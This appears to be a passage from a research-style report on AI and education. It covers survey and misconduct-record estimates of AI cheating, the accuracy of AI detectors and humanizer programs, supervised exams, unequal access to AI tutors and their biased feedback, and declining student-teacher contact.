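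Clearer rules could raise the measured rate of cheating even if students' behaviour stayed the same, because more of them would realise they had broken a rule. If a school allowed AI for homework, its rate would fall, even if students then used it to do more of their work.

A survey's date also matters, because both the tools and their use have changed quickly. In annual surveys by the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute, the share of undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026 (Stephenson and Armstrong, *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, 2026). Chirikov's data came from a time when chatbots were much worse at reasoning and at reading images. He told Kapoor that the survey already feels like it came "from a past life". His 9% is probably too low for today's students, but no newer survey of that size has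 used an indirect method.

### AI tutors and general chatbots

None of these surveys shows that using a purpose-built AI tutor makes students more likely to cheat. Their questions cover chatbots or "AI tools like ChatGPT", and the results do not separate students who use a tutor with guardrails from those who use only a general chatbot. A student who practises algebra with the school's tutor and has ChatGPT write an essay appears in the results only as an AI user who cheated.

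The extra cheating in the Middlebury College experiment came with access to ordinary ChatGPT, not an AI tutor. Some teachers fear that showing students how to use AI will encourage them to misuse it. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) found that computing students didn't report using AI more often for homework or programming projects after a structured lesson on its uses and limits. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group, relied on self-reports, and tested a lesson about AI instead of an AI tutor.

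An AI tutor might reduce cheating by helping students finish assignments they would otherwise have copied, or increase it by getting them used to asking AI whenever the work becomes difficult. To find out, researchers could randomly give some classes a tutor and later survey students in all the classes about cheating with any AI tool.

A list experiment would be a poor choice for this trial. If it were as imprecise as the Vietnamese one, researchers would need more than 50,000 students to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would need far fewer if they asked students directly about specific acts. Students would still under-report cheating, but this would matter less if students with and without the tutor under-reported it to the same extent.

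## Misconduct records, AI detectors and supervised exams

Unlike surveys, misconduct records don't depend on students' honesty, but they contain only the cases that a teacher noticed, reported and could prove. That is probably the main reason official rates of AI cheating are far below survey estimates.

### What schools and universities record

In summer 2025, exam boards in England penalised 4,735 students taking GCSEs, AS levels or A levels, the national exams for pupils aged about 16 to 18. That is 3.4 per 1,000, according to *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. Only 100 cases involved plagiarism with AI. The most common offence, in 44% of cases, was bringing a phone or similar device into the exam room.

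AI accounts for a much larger share of student malpractice in vocational courses than in GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual's *Malpractice in vocational and technical qualifications* (2026) covers courses that count towards school performance tables, where AI plagiarism made up 320 of the 1,195 student cases in 2024–25. Plagiarism of all kinds had grown from 5% to 34% of cases in two years, while the total number of cases fell. Coursework probably explains the difference, since many vocational courses rely on it more than GCSEs and A levels do, and Ofqual sees the risk from AI mainly in subjects with coursework.

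Universities record more cases per student. UNSW in Australia recorded 530 cases of unauthorised AI use in 2024, or about 6.5 per 1,000 students. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) gives figures from some of the 24 research universities in the UK's Russell Group.

| Where | Latest year | AI cases | AI cases a year earlier | Rate in the latest year |
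|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSEs, AS and A levels, England | Summer 2025 | 100 | 85 | 0.07 per 1,000 students |
| Vocational courses in performance tables, England | 2024–25 | 320 | Not recorded separately | 0.44 per 1,000 certificates |
| UNSW | 2024 | 530 | 166 | About 6.5 per 1,000 students |
| University of Sheffield | 2023–24 | 92 suspected | 6 suspected | Not given |
| Queen Mary University of London | 2023–24 | 89 suspected | 10 suspected | Not given |
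| University of Glasgow | 2023–24 | 130 suspected | 36 suspected | Not given |

Many Russell Group universities had no usable figures. Queen's University Belfast reported no suspected cases in either year. Southampton, Birmingham, Exeter and Imperial College London did not identify AI cases separately, and Cardiff and Warwick left record-keeping to departments. Like the surveys, these records don't separate AI tutors from general chatbots.

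### Why more cases need not mean more cheating

Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 students cheat with AI. Staff notice 20 of them and report 10, and a panel finds 8 guilty. The next year, the university makes reporting easier, and staff report all 20 they notice. If the panel finds the same share guilty, the number of guilty findings doubles to 16, although no more students have cheated.

UNSW thinks better detection and recording probably explain a large rise in low-level plagiarism cases in 2024. *Cheating now worst in functional skills exams* (Camden, 2026) reports that Ofqual gave a similar warning about its vocational figures.

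Changing the rules can also lower the number of recorded misconduct cases, just as it can lower the amount of cheating reported in surveys. Much of what counted as misconduct at the University of Sydney in 2024 no longer does, because students may now use AI in unsupervised assignments if they acknowledge it.

Universities can record far less misconduct than students admit to in surveys. Queen's University in Canada found 2.05% of its business students in breach of its rules, while 80% of students on its Commerce degree admitted to at least one breach in a 2024 survey, according to The Queen's Journal's *Senate report suggests most academic misconduct goes undetected*. The survey may have covered several years and the record only one, but even four years at 2% would total only about 8%.

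Records can also mislead about who cheats. International students made up 49.8% of coursework students at Sydney in 2024 but 71.6% of reported breaches, according to the University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* (2026) page. They were about two and a half times as likely as other students to be reported. The university says companies selling essays target international students. Staff may also be quicker to suspect a student whose written English is much better than their spoken English.

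### AI answers among real exam scripts

Submitting AI work without telling markers is the best way to measure how much of it they miss. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues did this at the University of Reading in summer 2023 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 alongside 1,134 real ones. Students took these exams at home and had two and a half hours for short answers or eight hours for an essay.

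Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The undetected scripts averaged just over five percentage points more than real students' work, or half a degree class. They scored lower than real students' work in the one final-year module, but that result comes from just three scripts.

The researchers pasted in the answers without editing them, so a student who edited them would have been harder to catch. But the university had no AI detector in its marking system, and markers had less experience of AI writing than they do now. At a 6% chance per script, a student who submitted ten such scripts would have roughly an even chance of at least one flag, if the chance was the same each time. A flag is only a suspicion, though, and the student could deny it.

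There is little evidence on newer models. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Deans and colleagues in which ChatGPT's graduate-level coursework passed and subject experts were only slightly better than chance at spotting it. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) mixed AI answers to eight first-year exams from 2024–25 with students' scripts for blind marking, but did not test whether markers could detect the AI answers.

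### How detectors work

Developers train an AI detector on many texts known to come from people or from AI. The detector learns differences in word choice and sentence structure, then scores a new text by how closely it resembles each group. Some early detectors relied on how predictable the words were, because language models tend to choose likely ones.

While plagiarism checkers can show a teacher the matching source, the University of Kentucky points out in its guidance that AI detectors can offer only a statistical estimate.

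A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written essays can be wrong in far more than 1% of its accusations. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector catches 90% of the AI essays. It will flag 90 AI essays and nine human ones, so one accusation in 11 will be false. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector will flag 18 of them and about ten human ones, and more than a third of the accusations will be false.

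Vanderbilt University in the US ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, in one year. It switched off Turnitin's AI detector after calculating that a 1% error rate would mean about 750 false flags, according to HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*.

### Accuracy in recent tests

Detectors have improved since 2023, when one test of 14 tools found overall accuracy below 80%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample, as well as every unedited text from recent AI models. With only 200 human texts, the true error rate on human writing could still be as high as about 1.5%. The sample also came from a public collection of abstracts, news articles and online posts, not student essays.

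A better check is to test detectors on essays written before ChatGPT existed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with university application essays, and the same two detectors falsely flagged very few. But GPTZero's rate of false flags rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Because applicants submit several essays each, an applicant is more likely to be falsely flagged than a single essay is.

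In a test of 81 essays, Turnitin also struggled with those that were partly AI-written, though it flagged none of the fully human ones (Luckhurst, 2026, *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*). Turnitin's vice-president of AI replied that the company deliberately misses some AI text to keep false flags below 1%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*.

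Weaker AI detectors can disagree widely about the same text. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) ran 36 student texts through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT. The two detectors' scores differed by 26 percentage points on average and by as much as 80.

### What editing does to accuracy

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested AI detectors on published abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether such a flag is a false accusation depends on the rules, since some teachers allow students to polish their wording with AI and others ban it.

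In the example of 1,000 essays, suppose 200 of the 900 honest students used AI for permitted edits, and the detector flags 40% of them. That adds 80 false accusations to the seven against the other honest students. The detector also flags 90 AI-written essays, so about half of all accusations would be false.

Students can disguise AI text more heavily with "humanizer" programs, which rewrite it to get past detectors. After such rewriting, more than 96% of the AI texts in the same study escaped both Pangram and GPTZero. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a conflicting result from a 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram made almost no errors even on humanized text. The studies may have used different humanizers and kinds of text. Humanizer companies can also keep adjusting their programs until the output gets past a detector, so a detector's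 score in last year's test is weak evidence of how well it works now.

The students most at risk from a detector may be those who need language help. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth graders. Topaz and Bahl (2026) cite this in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* as evidence that a flag can reflect who a student is. The 61% figure is too old to apply to today's detectors, but a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has AI translate it is still at risk of being flagged, because the final wording comes from AI.

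### When a score becomes an accusation

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024. About 90% of them involved AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Turnitin warns customers not to punish a student based only on its AI score, but documents show that the university regularly relied on the score alone (RNZ, 2025).

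One nursing student waited six months for a decision, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university says the published figures were substantially overstated and that it dismissed about a quarter of referrals. Because the evidence was often weak, the other three quarters can't all count as proven cheating. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

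Other universities are seeking evidence from the students themselves. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at 140 universities, found growing reliance on signed declarations, admissions and vivas, in which staff question students about their work. It also found fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. A viva can reveal that a student doesn't understand their own essay, but an honest student who fears expulsion may also answer badly.

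### A take-home exam and a supervised one

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, let 86 students take a closed-book midterm at home. They averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.8, down from 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI.

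Topaz and Bahl compared individual students' scores to test whether nerves or a harder final explained the drop, as some people had suggested. If the final had simply been harder, most students would have lost a similar number of points, but one gained four and another lost 100. The best students in the midterm would also still have tended to do best in the final. The correlation between the two exams, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated scores, would then have been about 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06.

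In simulated classes where both exams measured the same ability, the researchers almost never saw this pattern. AI-written midterms would produce it, but so would a final that tested very different material. Serrano also found that many students had used the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT gave him. The scores are a good reason to retest the class, but they aren't enough to identify who cheated.

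### What supervision changes and costs

People scored lower on supervised tests even before ChatGPT. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of two online courses in which scores fell by 14 and 19 percentage points after the university introduced webcam supervision. Across 49 studies of ability tests, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision. Less cheating probably explains much of the gap, though being watched may also make people nervous.

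Some US colleges have already changed how they give exams. Princeton scheduled 49 take-home finals in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier. It has also dropped a 133-year-old ban on supervising exams, and Oberlin College now lets professors supervise tests (Sarat, 2026, *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*).

In the UK, by contrast, 78% of universities set remote online exams in 2024, while only 10% had online supervision. These figures come from information requests by Phil Newton, who also ran the UK list experiment on cheating, and were reported in 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026), a Chinese news article.

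Supervised exams require rooms and staff, and online exams became popular partly because they reduce the need for both. Scarfe and colleagues note that exams at home can also suit students with mental health conditions or other responsibilities, although universities made special arrangements for such students before exams moved online. Whether a return to exam halls harms disabled students will depend on how easily they can get a separate room, extra time or a computer.

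Exam halls are no longer fully secure either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a New Zealand case involving smart glasses, which an expert described as a small visible part of a larger problem.

The alternatives have practical limits of their own:

- **Oral exams:** Fifteen minutes each for 200 students takes one examiner 50 hours. That may be no more than marking 200 essays, but it doubles the work if students also write the essay. Students with a stammer or severe anxiety may need another format.
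- **Handwritten work:** A student at home can copy out an AI answer by hand. Handwriting in class prevents this, but puts some students with dyslexia or limited hand movement at a disadvantage unless they can type on a computer without internet access.
- **Records of drafts:** A document's edit history can help an honest student answer an accusation. It is weaker evidence against a dishonest one, who can type in AI text gradually or ask for a rough draft to revise.

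### More supervision or different assignments

In an August 2026 report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Newton argues that supervision should become the norm for tests, whether written or oral, in person or online, and that unsupervised remote exams should end immediately. The report also recommends telling employers how graduates earned their grades. The argument for supervision is strongest where students must know something without help, as nurses must when they calculate a dose.

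*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) argues that universities should worry less about who wrote a text and more about validity, meaning whether an assessment measures what it claims to measure. If the aim is to test how well students can do research with AI, banning AI makes the test less valid. An assignment might instead ask students to find errors in an AI's analysis and defend their corrections in person. But if students do that assignment unsupervised, they can use AI to find the errors too.

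The two sides agree more than they appear to, since a well-designed assessment of unaided knowledge needs supervision. They differ mainly over how much of a degree should be assessed this way. Supervision has a measured effect on scores, while the case for redesign rests more on argument, but a three-hour exam can't replace a dissertation.

Since the second half of 2025, the University of Sydney has let students use AI in unsupervised work if they acknowledge it, but has banned it in supervised assessments unless the course coordinator permits it. This meant reclassifying about 25,000 assessments, according to Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities. The policy gives students clear rules and spares staff from enforcing a ban they can't check, but marks for unsupervised work are a poor measure of what a student can do alone.

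If coursework carries enough weight, a student can pass a course on AI-written work alone. For example, if coursework counts for 60% of the course and a supervised exam for 40%, a student whose AI-written coursework scores 70% has 42 points before the exam. With a pass mark of 40, that student can pass the course with zero in the exam. Requiring students to pass the exam as well prevents this.

### Distance courses

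Distance courses with no supervised exam are the most exposed to AI cheating. AI agents that operate a web browser can open the course site, read the material, take the quizzes and post in the discussion forum while the student does something else. Logins and time spent on each page are then no longer evidence that the student was there. Assigning a personal reaction to the week's reading doesn't help much either, because the agent can read it too.

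A distance course could keep its online teaching and add one supervised exam that students must pass. Webcam supervision is convenient, but a camera can miss a second device. Local test centres are more secure, but many people study at a distance because a job, a disability or caring for a relative makes travel difficult. Even one compulsory trip could keep them from taking the course, so a provider would need to offer several exam dates, as well as home visits or closely supervised video exams for those who can't travel.

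## Unequal access, use and treatment by AI tutors

AI tutors can widen inequality if poorer pupils are less likely to have one, less likely to use it, or learn less from it. Researchers have good figures on how many students use AI, weaker ones on what schools provide, and few on how much different groups learn from it.

### What schools provide

AI is spreading much faster in rich American schools than in poor ones, according to Ezell (2026) in the Fortune commentary *Our K-12 school system is sending us a message*. Early surveys by the research organisation RAND support this claim. In 2023–24, 13% of principals in the poorest US schools said their school or district had provided guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the richest. By autumn 2024, 39% of high-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 67% of low-poverty districts, according to a later RAND survey reported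 by Education Week. Based on districts' plans, RAND expected nearly all low-poverty districts to have done so by autumn 2025.

The evidence was less clear by the winter of 2025–26, when Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 US principals for *AI Diffusion Gaps*. They combined seven measures, including written rules, teacher training and AI tutoring software, into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. Public schools whose pupils were one standard deviation (SD) more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 46th or 47th.

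Private schools scored about 0.4 SD lower than ordinary public schools, even though most charge fees. Charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves, also scored lower. Campos and Singleton suggest that such schools may lack the support and the contacts with software companies that a district has, or may have other priorities.

Among public schools, district size accounts for about a third of the gap between richer and poorer schools, though this estimate is imprecise. A large district can write one policy and organise training for dozens of schools. Spending per pupil explains little of the rest. Schools whose principals believed AI had improved learning scored 0.5 SD higher, but this belief was about as common in poor schools as in rich ones. Convincing more principals would therefore probably raise scores everywhere without narrowing the gap.

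A low score on the index isn't necessarily bad for pupils. A school scores higher if its principal uses AI for paperwork, for example, and in the Turkish trial an AI assistant for teachers left pupils less motivated. The survey also found that 76% of schools had no licence for AI tutoring software. At most American schools, rich or poor, pupils who want AI help therefore have to find it themselves, and they usually find a general chatbot without guardrails.

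### Who can get a good chatbot

The share of students who use AI is a minimum for the share who have access to it. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school. The other 46% include students who could use AI but don't want to, as well as those without a suitable device or connection.

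Few UK undergraduates now lack access to AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 of them in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI in some way. When asked what put them off using AI for their studies, 17% said the tools were too expensive, down from 20% a year earlier, and 12% said AI was hard to access. Many more (42%) feared that their university would accuse them of cheating.

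Some students may use a free version with a weaker model or tighter limits, while others pay for a better one. Universities can remove that difference by buying a tool for everybody. The share of students who said their university provided AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38% in the latest survey. Most of them named ChatGPT, though, and some may have meant only that their university lets them use the free version.

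Paying for a better chatbot doesn't necessarily help a student learn, since a stronger model is also a better ghostwriter.

### Differences between students in the UK

Because 95% of undergraduates use AI, rich and poor students can differ little in whether they use it at all, but Stephenson and Armstrong found differences in what they use it for. Among students from households where the main earner has a managerial or professional job, 59% used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those where the main earner has a manual job or no job. For both writing code and analysing data, the figures were about 20% and 13%.

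The survey doesn't show what causes these gaps. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that cost can't be the only reason, because ChatGPT has a free version. Students' choice of degree may matter, since computing students have more use for AI-written code than history students do, and the comparison doesn't adjust for subject.

Students also start university with different amounts of practice with AI. About a third said they had not used generative AI at school, and men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used it. The large US university survey also found that women and low-income students used AI less. Students who start late may be able to catch up easily, however. In the Chilean econometrics course, three emails on how to study with the tool were followed by higher exam scores, and a university could send such emails to every new student.

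### The five percent problem

Many school pupils have learning software but barely use it. Education researchers call this the "five percent problem", after the rule of thumb that only about 5% use it as intended. According to Barshay, the others either don't log in at home or sit idly through the screen time their school has scheduled.

Low use limits what even an excellent AI tutor can do for a school. If 5% of pupils use a program properly and each gains 0.3 SD, the average gain across all pupils is only 0.015 SD. The program may also widen inequality if the pupils who use it properly were already doing well. In the US reading trials, the pupils who never opened the platform tended to have lower scores from the start.

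Adding a chatbot to learning software does not ensure that students use it much. Researchers randomly assigned students in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise maths with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, between 2024 and 2026. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the researchers called engagement "thin", according to LA School Report.

In 2025–26, half of the 6,000 pupils with Goblins, the Arizona maths tutor, solved at least two problems a week. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which is a more common recommendation for learning software. Two problems might take a pupil ten minutes, so whether Goblins avoided the five percent problem depends on how much practice a pupil needs.

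The pupils who reached two problems a week had a 0.11 SD lead. If Goblins caused it, the average pupil's score rose by about 0.055 SD, more than three times the gain from the excellent program that only 5% of pupils use properly. But keener pupils or better teachers could also explain the lead. Teachers chose the problems, and some set them for a whole class while others didn't use Goblins. Teachers who set extra practice may also teach better in other ways.

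Goblins did seem to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, whom software often fails to engage. Jing Liu, who led the study, told Barshay that this may be because pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which replied in English, Spanish or one of six other languages. A simpler explanation is that teachers may have told these pupils to use it, since the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils. That would still be useful for schools to know, because any teacher can set two problems a week.

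### How students use the same tutor

Students who use an AI tutor equally often can still use it in different ways. In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed spring 2025 logs from an AI tutor built into a commercial learning platform. The logs covered 11,406 course enrolments at ten universities and colleges, three of them classed as highly selective.

About 61% of students tried the tutor. Half of those who tried it had five conversations or fewer over the semester, while the most active quarter had at least 19. Students at selective institutions were no more likely to try it and didn't use it significantly more, but their conversations differed from those of other students.

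| Type of conversation | Highly selective institutions | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Deep: long, with questions about why or how | 19% | 12% |
| Routine: short questions during the term | 59% | 40% |
| Exam-driven: short questions near exams | 11% | 37% |
| Shallow: copied-in questions and requests for answers | 11% | 10% |

Students at selective institutions asked more probing questions, but there is no sign that they copied less. The largest differences were in timing, and the courses may explain them. Any group of students will revise more in July if their course has one big exam that month.

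Students' habits also seemed to persist. A student's next conversation was shallow 47% of the time after a shallow one, compared with 7% after a deep one.

The comparison includes only three selective institutions, which is a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues allow for similarities between students in the same class, but not between classes at the same university. Some universities ran workshops on the tutor, and one good workshop programme at a selective university could explain much of the gap in deep conversations. The ten institutions are also not typical, because they had the highest adoption rates among the hundreds that use the platform.

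The logs also don't include students' family background or grades, so they can't show whether poorer students at a selective university use the tutor in the same way as their richer classmates. Attainment may affect how students use the tutor more than income does. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an introductory chemistry course in which stronger students used an AI tutor selectively, while weaker ones tended to ask it for help before trying the problem.

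### The same essay from different students

An AI tutor could also treat students unequally by giving some of them worse feedback. Students would struggle to notice this because they see only their own comments. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested for it in *Marked Pedagogies* by having four general-purpose models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. They asked for the feedback that would best meet the student's needs, then repeated the request for the same essay with one added sentence about the student, saying, for example, that the student was Black or that the student was unmotivated. Because the essay stayed the same, any difference in the comments came from the description or from chance.

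| Description of the student | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Has a learning disability | simpler, shorter, let's | analysis, argument, reasoning |
| Black, compared with white | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, grammar |
| Hispanic, compared with white | English, vocabulary, family | evidence, argument, reasoning |
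| Female, compared with male | love, empathy, feel | explain, claim, data |
| Unmotivated, compared with motivated | let's, great, love | clarity, structure, nuanced |

When essays were attributed to Hispanic students, the models corrected the English much as they did for English learners, even though the same essays were also attributed to white students. The models more often advised white students to avoid the first person and add evidence. They gave Black students more praise and encouragement to write about their own experience. One comment to a girl read, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"

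A student who is told only that their story is powerful doesn't learn that their third paragraph has no evidence. Earlier research found that human teachers, especially white teachers, also praised minority students' work too much and held back criticism, so going back to human marking would not remove the bias. But a popular model's bias can affect students in thousands of schools, far more than the few classes one teacher reaches.

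The size of the changes is harder to judge. When the prompt identified the student as an English learner, words typical of feedback to such students rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. Tan and colleagues had picked those words because they distinguished the two sets of feedback, so some increase was inevitable. They also didn't test whether the changes affected how well students revised their essays. An English learner may well want more help with verb tenses, though preferably not at the expense of help with the argument. It is much harder to justify changing the advice because of a student's race.

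The bias was smaller and less consistent when the models had only a name that suggested a student's race or sex. The risk is therefore greatest in systems that put a student's record into the prompt, as some schools may do hoping for more personal feedback. Eedi's current trial gives its AI tutor a pupil's past results and misunderstandings. These are more useful than race for deciding what to teach next, but a record of low marks could still bias the tutor towards less demanding teaching. In the essay test, students described as low achievers got more short corrections and fewer suggestions for developing their ideas.

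The four models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old, and none was built specifically as an AI tutor. Schools can repeat the test on a current product in an afternoon. They could submit the wrong answer x = 7 to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 many times with each of several descriptions of the student, then compare how often the tutor asks what the 3 multiplies instead of just saying "Great try!"

### Languages with less training data

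Students who don't work in English may also get worse help, because many languages have little text online for models to learn from. An AI tutor that can chat in a language may still explain fractions badly in it, so the number of languages a tutor advertises is a poor measure of its quality. The essay test covered only English, and the Sierra Leone trial didn't compare lessons in English with lessons in Krio.

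Researchers could easily test whether an AI tutor responds equally well in different languages. They could give it the same wrong answers in English, Spanish and Krio, and have maths teachers fluent in each language mark the replies without knowing which product they came from. They should also check whether the tutor can interpret informal spelling and mixed languages, because many teenagers type that way.

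Gaps in training data can affect the content of an AI tutor's answers as well as their wording. In a study summarised by Stephenson and Armstrong, medical students who relied too much on an AI diagnostic tool missed important details, for instance where the tool's training data came mostly from people in the Global North.

### A tutor for those who can't pay for one

One reason to expect AI tutors to reduce inequality is that access to private tutoring is already unequal. *Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor* (2024), the paper on the Ghanaian WhatsApp tutor, points out that good tutors in West Africa and many other poorer regions are so scarce and expensive that many learners can't get one.

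Suppose a richer pupil has a human tutor who raises their score by 0.30 SD, and a poorer pupil has no tutor. Both then get an AI tutor, which adds 0.15 SD for the poorer pupil but only 0.05 SD for the richer one, who already gets most of the help they need. The gap between them falls from 0.30 to 0.20 SD.

In the African trials, children whose families could rarely afford a tutor learned more with AI, which supports the first half of this argument. The trials don't show that the gap with richer children closes, and within the Nigerian programme better-off students gained more than poorer ones.

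Some UK students describe getting from AI the kind of help that others get from a parent or private tutor. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 28% said they were more likely to use AI because it offers support outside normal study hours. One student liked being able to ask questions as often as necessary "without being turned away". The survey doesn't show whether students with less help at home value this most, as they should if the argument is right.

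The effect of AI tutors on inequality depends largely on whether they replace human help or work best alongside it. In the example, the richer pupil gains little because the AI repeats what the human tutor already does. But in the study of medical students, those who had both the AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those with the AI alone scored lowest and felt most confident. If the same is true in schools, AI will help most where pupils already have good teachers or parents who check their work, and the gap will grow.

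The most useful comparison would be between poorer pupils who get only an AI tutor and those who also get regular help from an adult. If the first group gained nearly as much as the second, cheap AI tutoring could do much of what its supporters hope.

### Gaps in use and gaps in learning

Lower use of AI among poorer students is a disadvantage only if the AI helps students learn, though news reports often treat it as a disadvantage in itself. In the Chinese county, better-off pupils were more likely to use AI, and the pupils who used it most had the largest exam losses. Helping poorer pupils there use general chatbots as much as better-off pupils did would probably have lowered their scores.

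The difference in how many richer and poorer students use AI may have little effect on the learning gap between them. In the UK, 59% of richer students and 51% of poorer ones use AI to generate text. If each user learned 0.2 SD less as a result, richer students would lose 0.118 SD on average and poorer students 0.102 SD, narrowing the gap by 0.016 SD. If each user gained 0.2 SD instead, the gap would widen by the same amount.

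Differences in how students use AI could matter far more. If 60% of both groups used it, and richer users gained 0.1 SD while poorer users lost 0.1 SD, the gap would grow by 0.12 SD, more than seven times as much. Surveys that only count users would miss this inequality. Something like this may have happened in the Maryland trial. Liu and colleagues gave whole classes the same assistant and estimated larger losses among students whose parents hadn't been to university, but the doubts about that trial apply to this result too.

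AI can raise a student's grades while reducing how much they learn. A UK student who avoided AI complained that classmates who used it in their essays were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work." Where essays and homework count for much of the grade, poorer students who use AI less could learn more than richer ones and still get worse grades, and employers and admissions officers would see only the grades.

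## Observed and reported changes in contact between students and teachers

Some university instructors have counted fewer visits and questions from students since chatbots spread, and half of the students in a US survey said AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. But visits can fall for other reasons, and students can feel less connected to a teacher they see as often as before.

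### Emptier office hours

The most detailed count comes from a programming course at Virginia Tech. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, recorded posts on the course's online forum and visits to office hours, the set times when students can drop in for help. Dividing their counts by enrolment gives these rates:

| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
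|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | Not available |
| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | Not available |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Office-hour visits halved between spring 2024 and spring 2025, before the course allowed chatbots. They rose slightly in autumn 2025, when the instructors allowed AI. But the instructors also began offering test retakes, and students who wanted to review their first attempt had to come to office hours. The extra visits may therefore have been test reviews rather than requests for help. Students also rated the instructors as more caring than a year earlier (5.3 on a six-point scale, up from 4.7), but this may be due as much to the retakes as to the AI policy.

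Some instructors describe steeper falls. The Daily Trojan (2026) reports that Sanjay Madhav, who teaches programming at the University of Southern California, used to see 10 to 15 students a week in office hours and now sees one or two at most. In *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), an instructor recalls getting about six visits a week in 2022 but three in a whole quarter of 2023. The instructor later stopped logging in to the online sessions and says "no one seemed to notice".

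Instructors whose students have stopped visiting have more reason to write about it than those who see no change, so these accounts probably exaggerate the typical fall in contact. One exception is *Students Aren’t Asking for Help Anymore. That Could Be a Good Thing*, by the blogger practicespace, who let students use AI. The blogger had as many visitors as before and found their questions deeper, although a colleague's forum had 48% fewer discussion threads.

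AI is only one possible cause of the decline in contact. Times Higher Education's *Death of office hours 'damaging student-tutor relationships'* (2025) also mentions larger classes and students' part-time jobs. *Why students have stopped coming to class*, from HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education research, attributes falling attendance to the pandemic. It cites a survey in which the share of 18-year-olds willing to work extra hours fell from 54% in early 2020 to 36% in 2022. But the pandemic is a poor explanation for the falls at Virginia Tech, which were sharpest in late 2024 and early 2025. Better chatbots would fit that timing, but so might a change in staff or assignments.

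Programming may also be a special case, because chatbots are very good at it. One study found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looked at discussion groups where people ask factual questions and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%, although its main comparison ended before the largest changes in posting.

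School pupils have less choice about seeing their teachers, since lessons are compulsory. In the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, students in at least some countries reported more support from their science teachers than in 2015. By then only 14% of students never or almost never used AI for schoolwork, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The ten-year comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, but it gives no sign of a general collapse in support from teachers.

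### Offering AI to some students and not others

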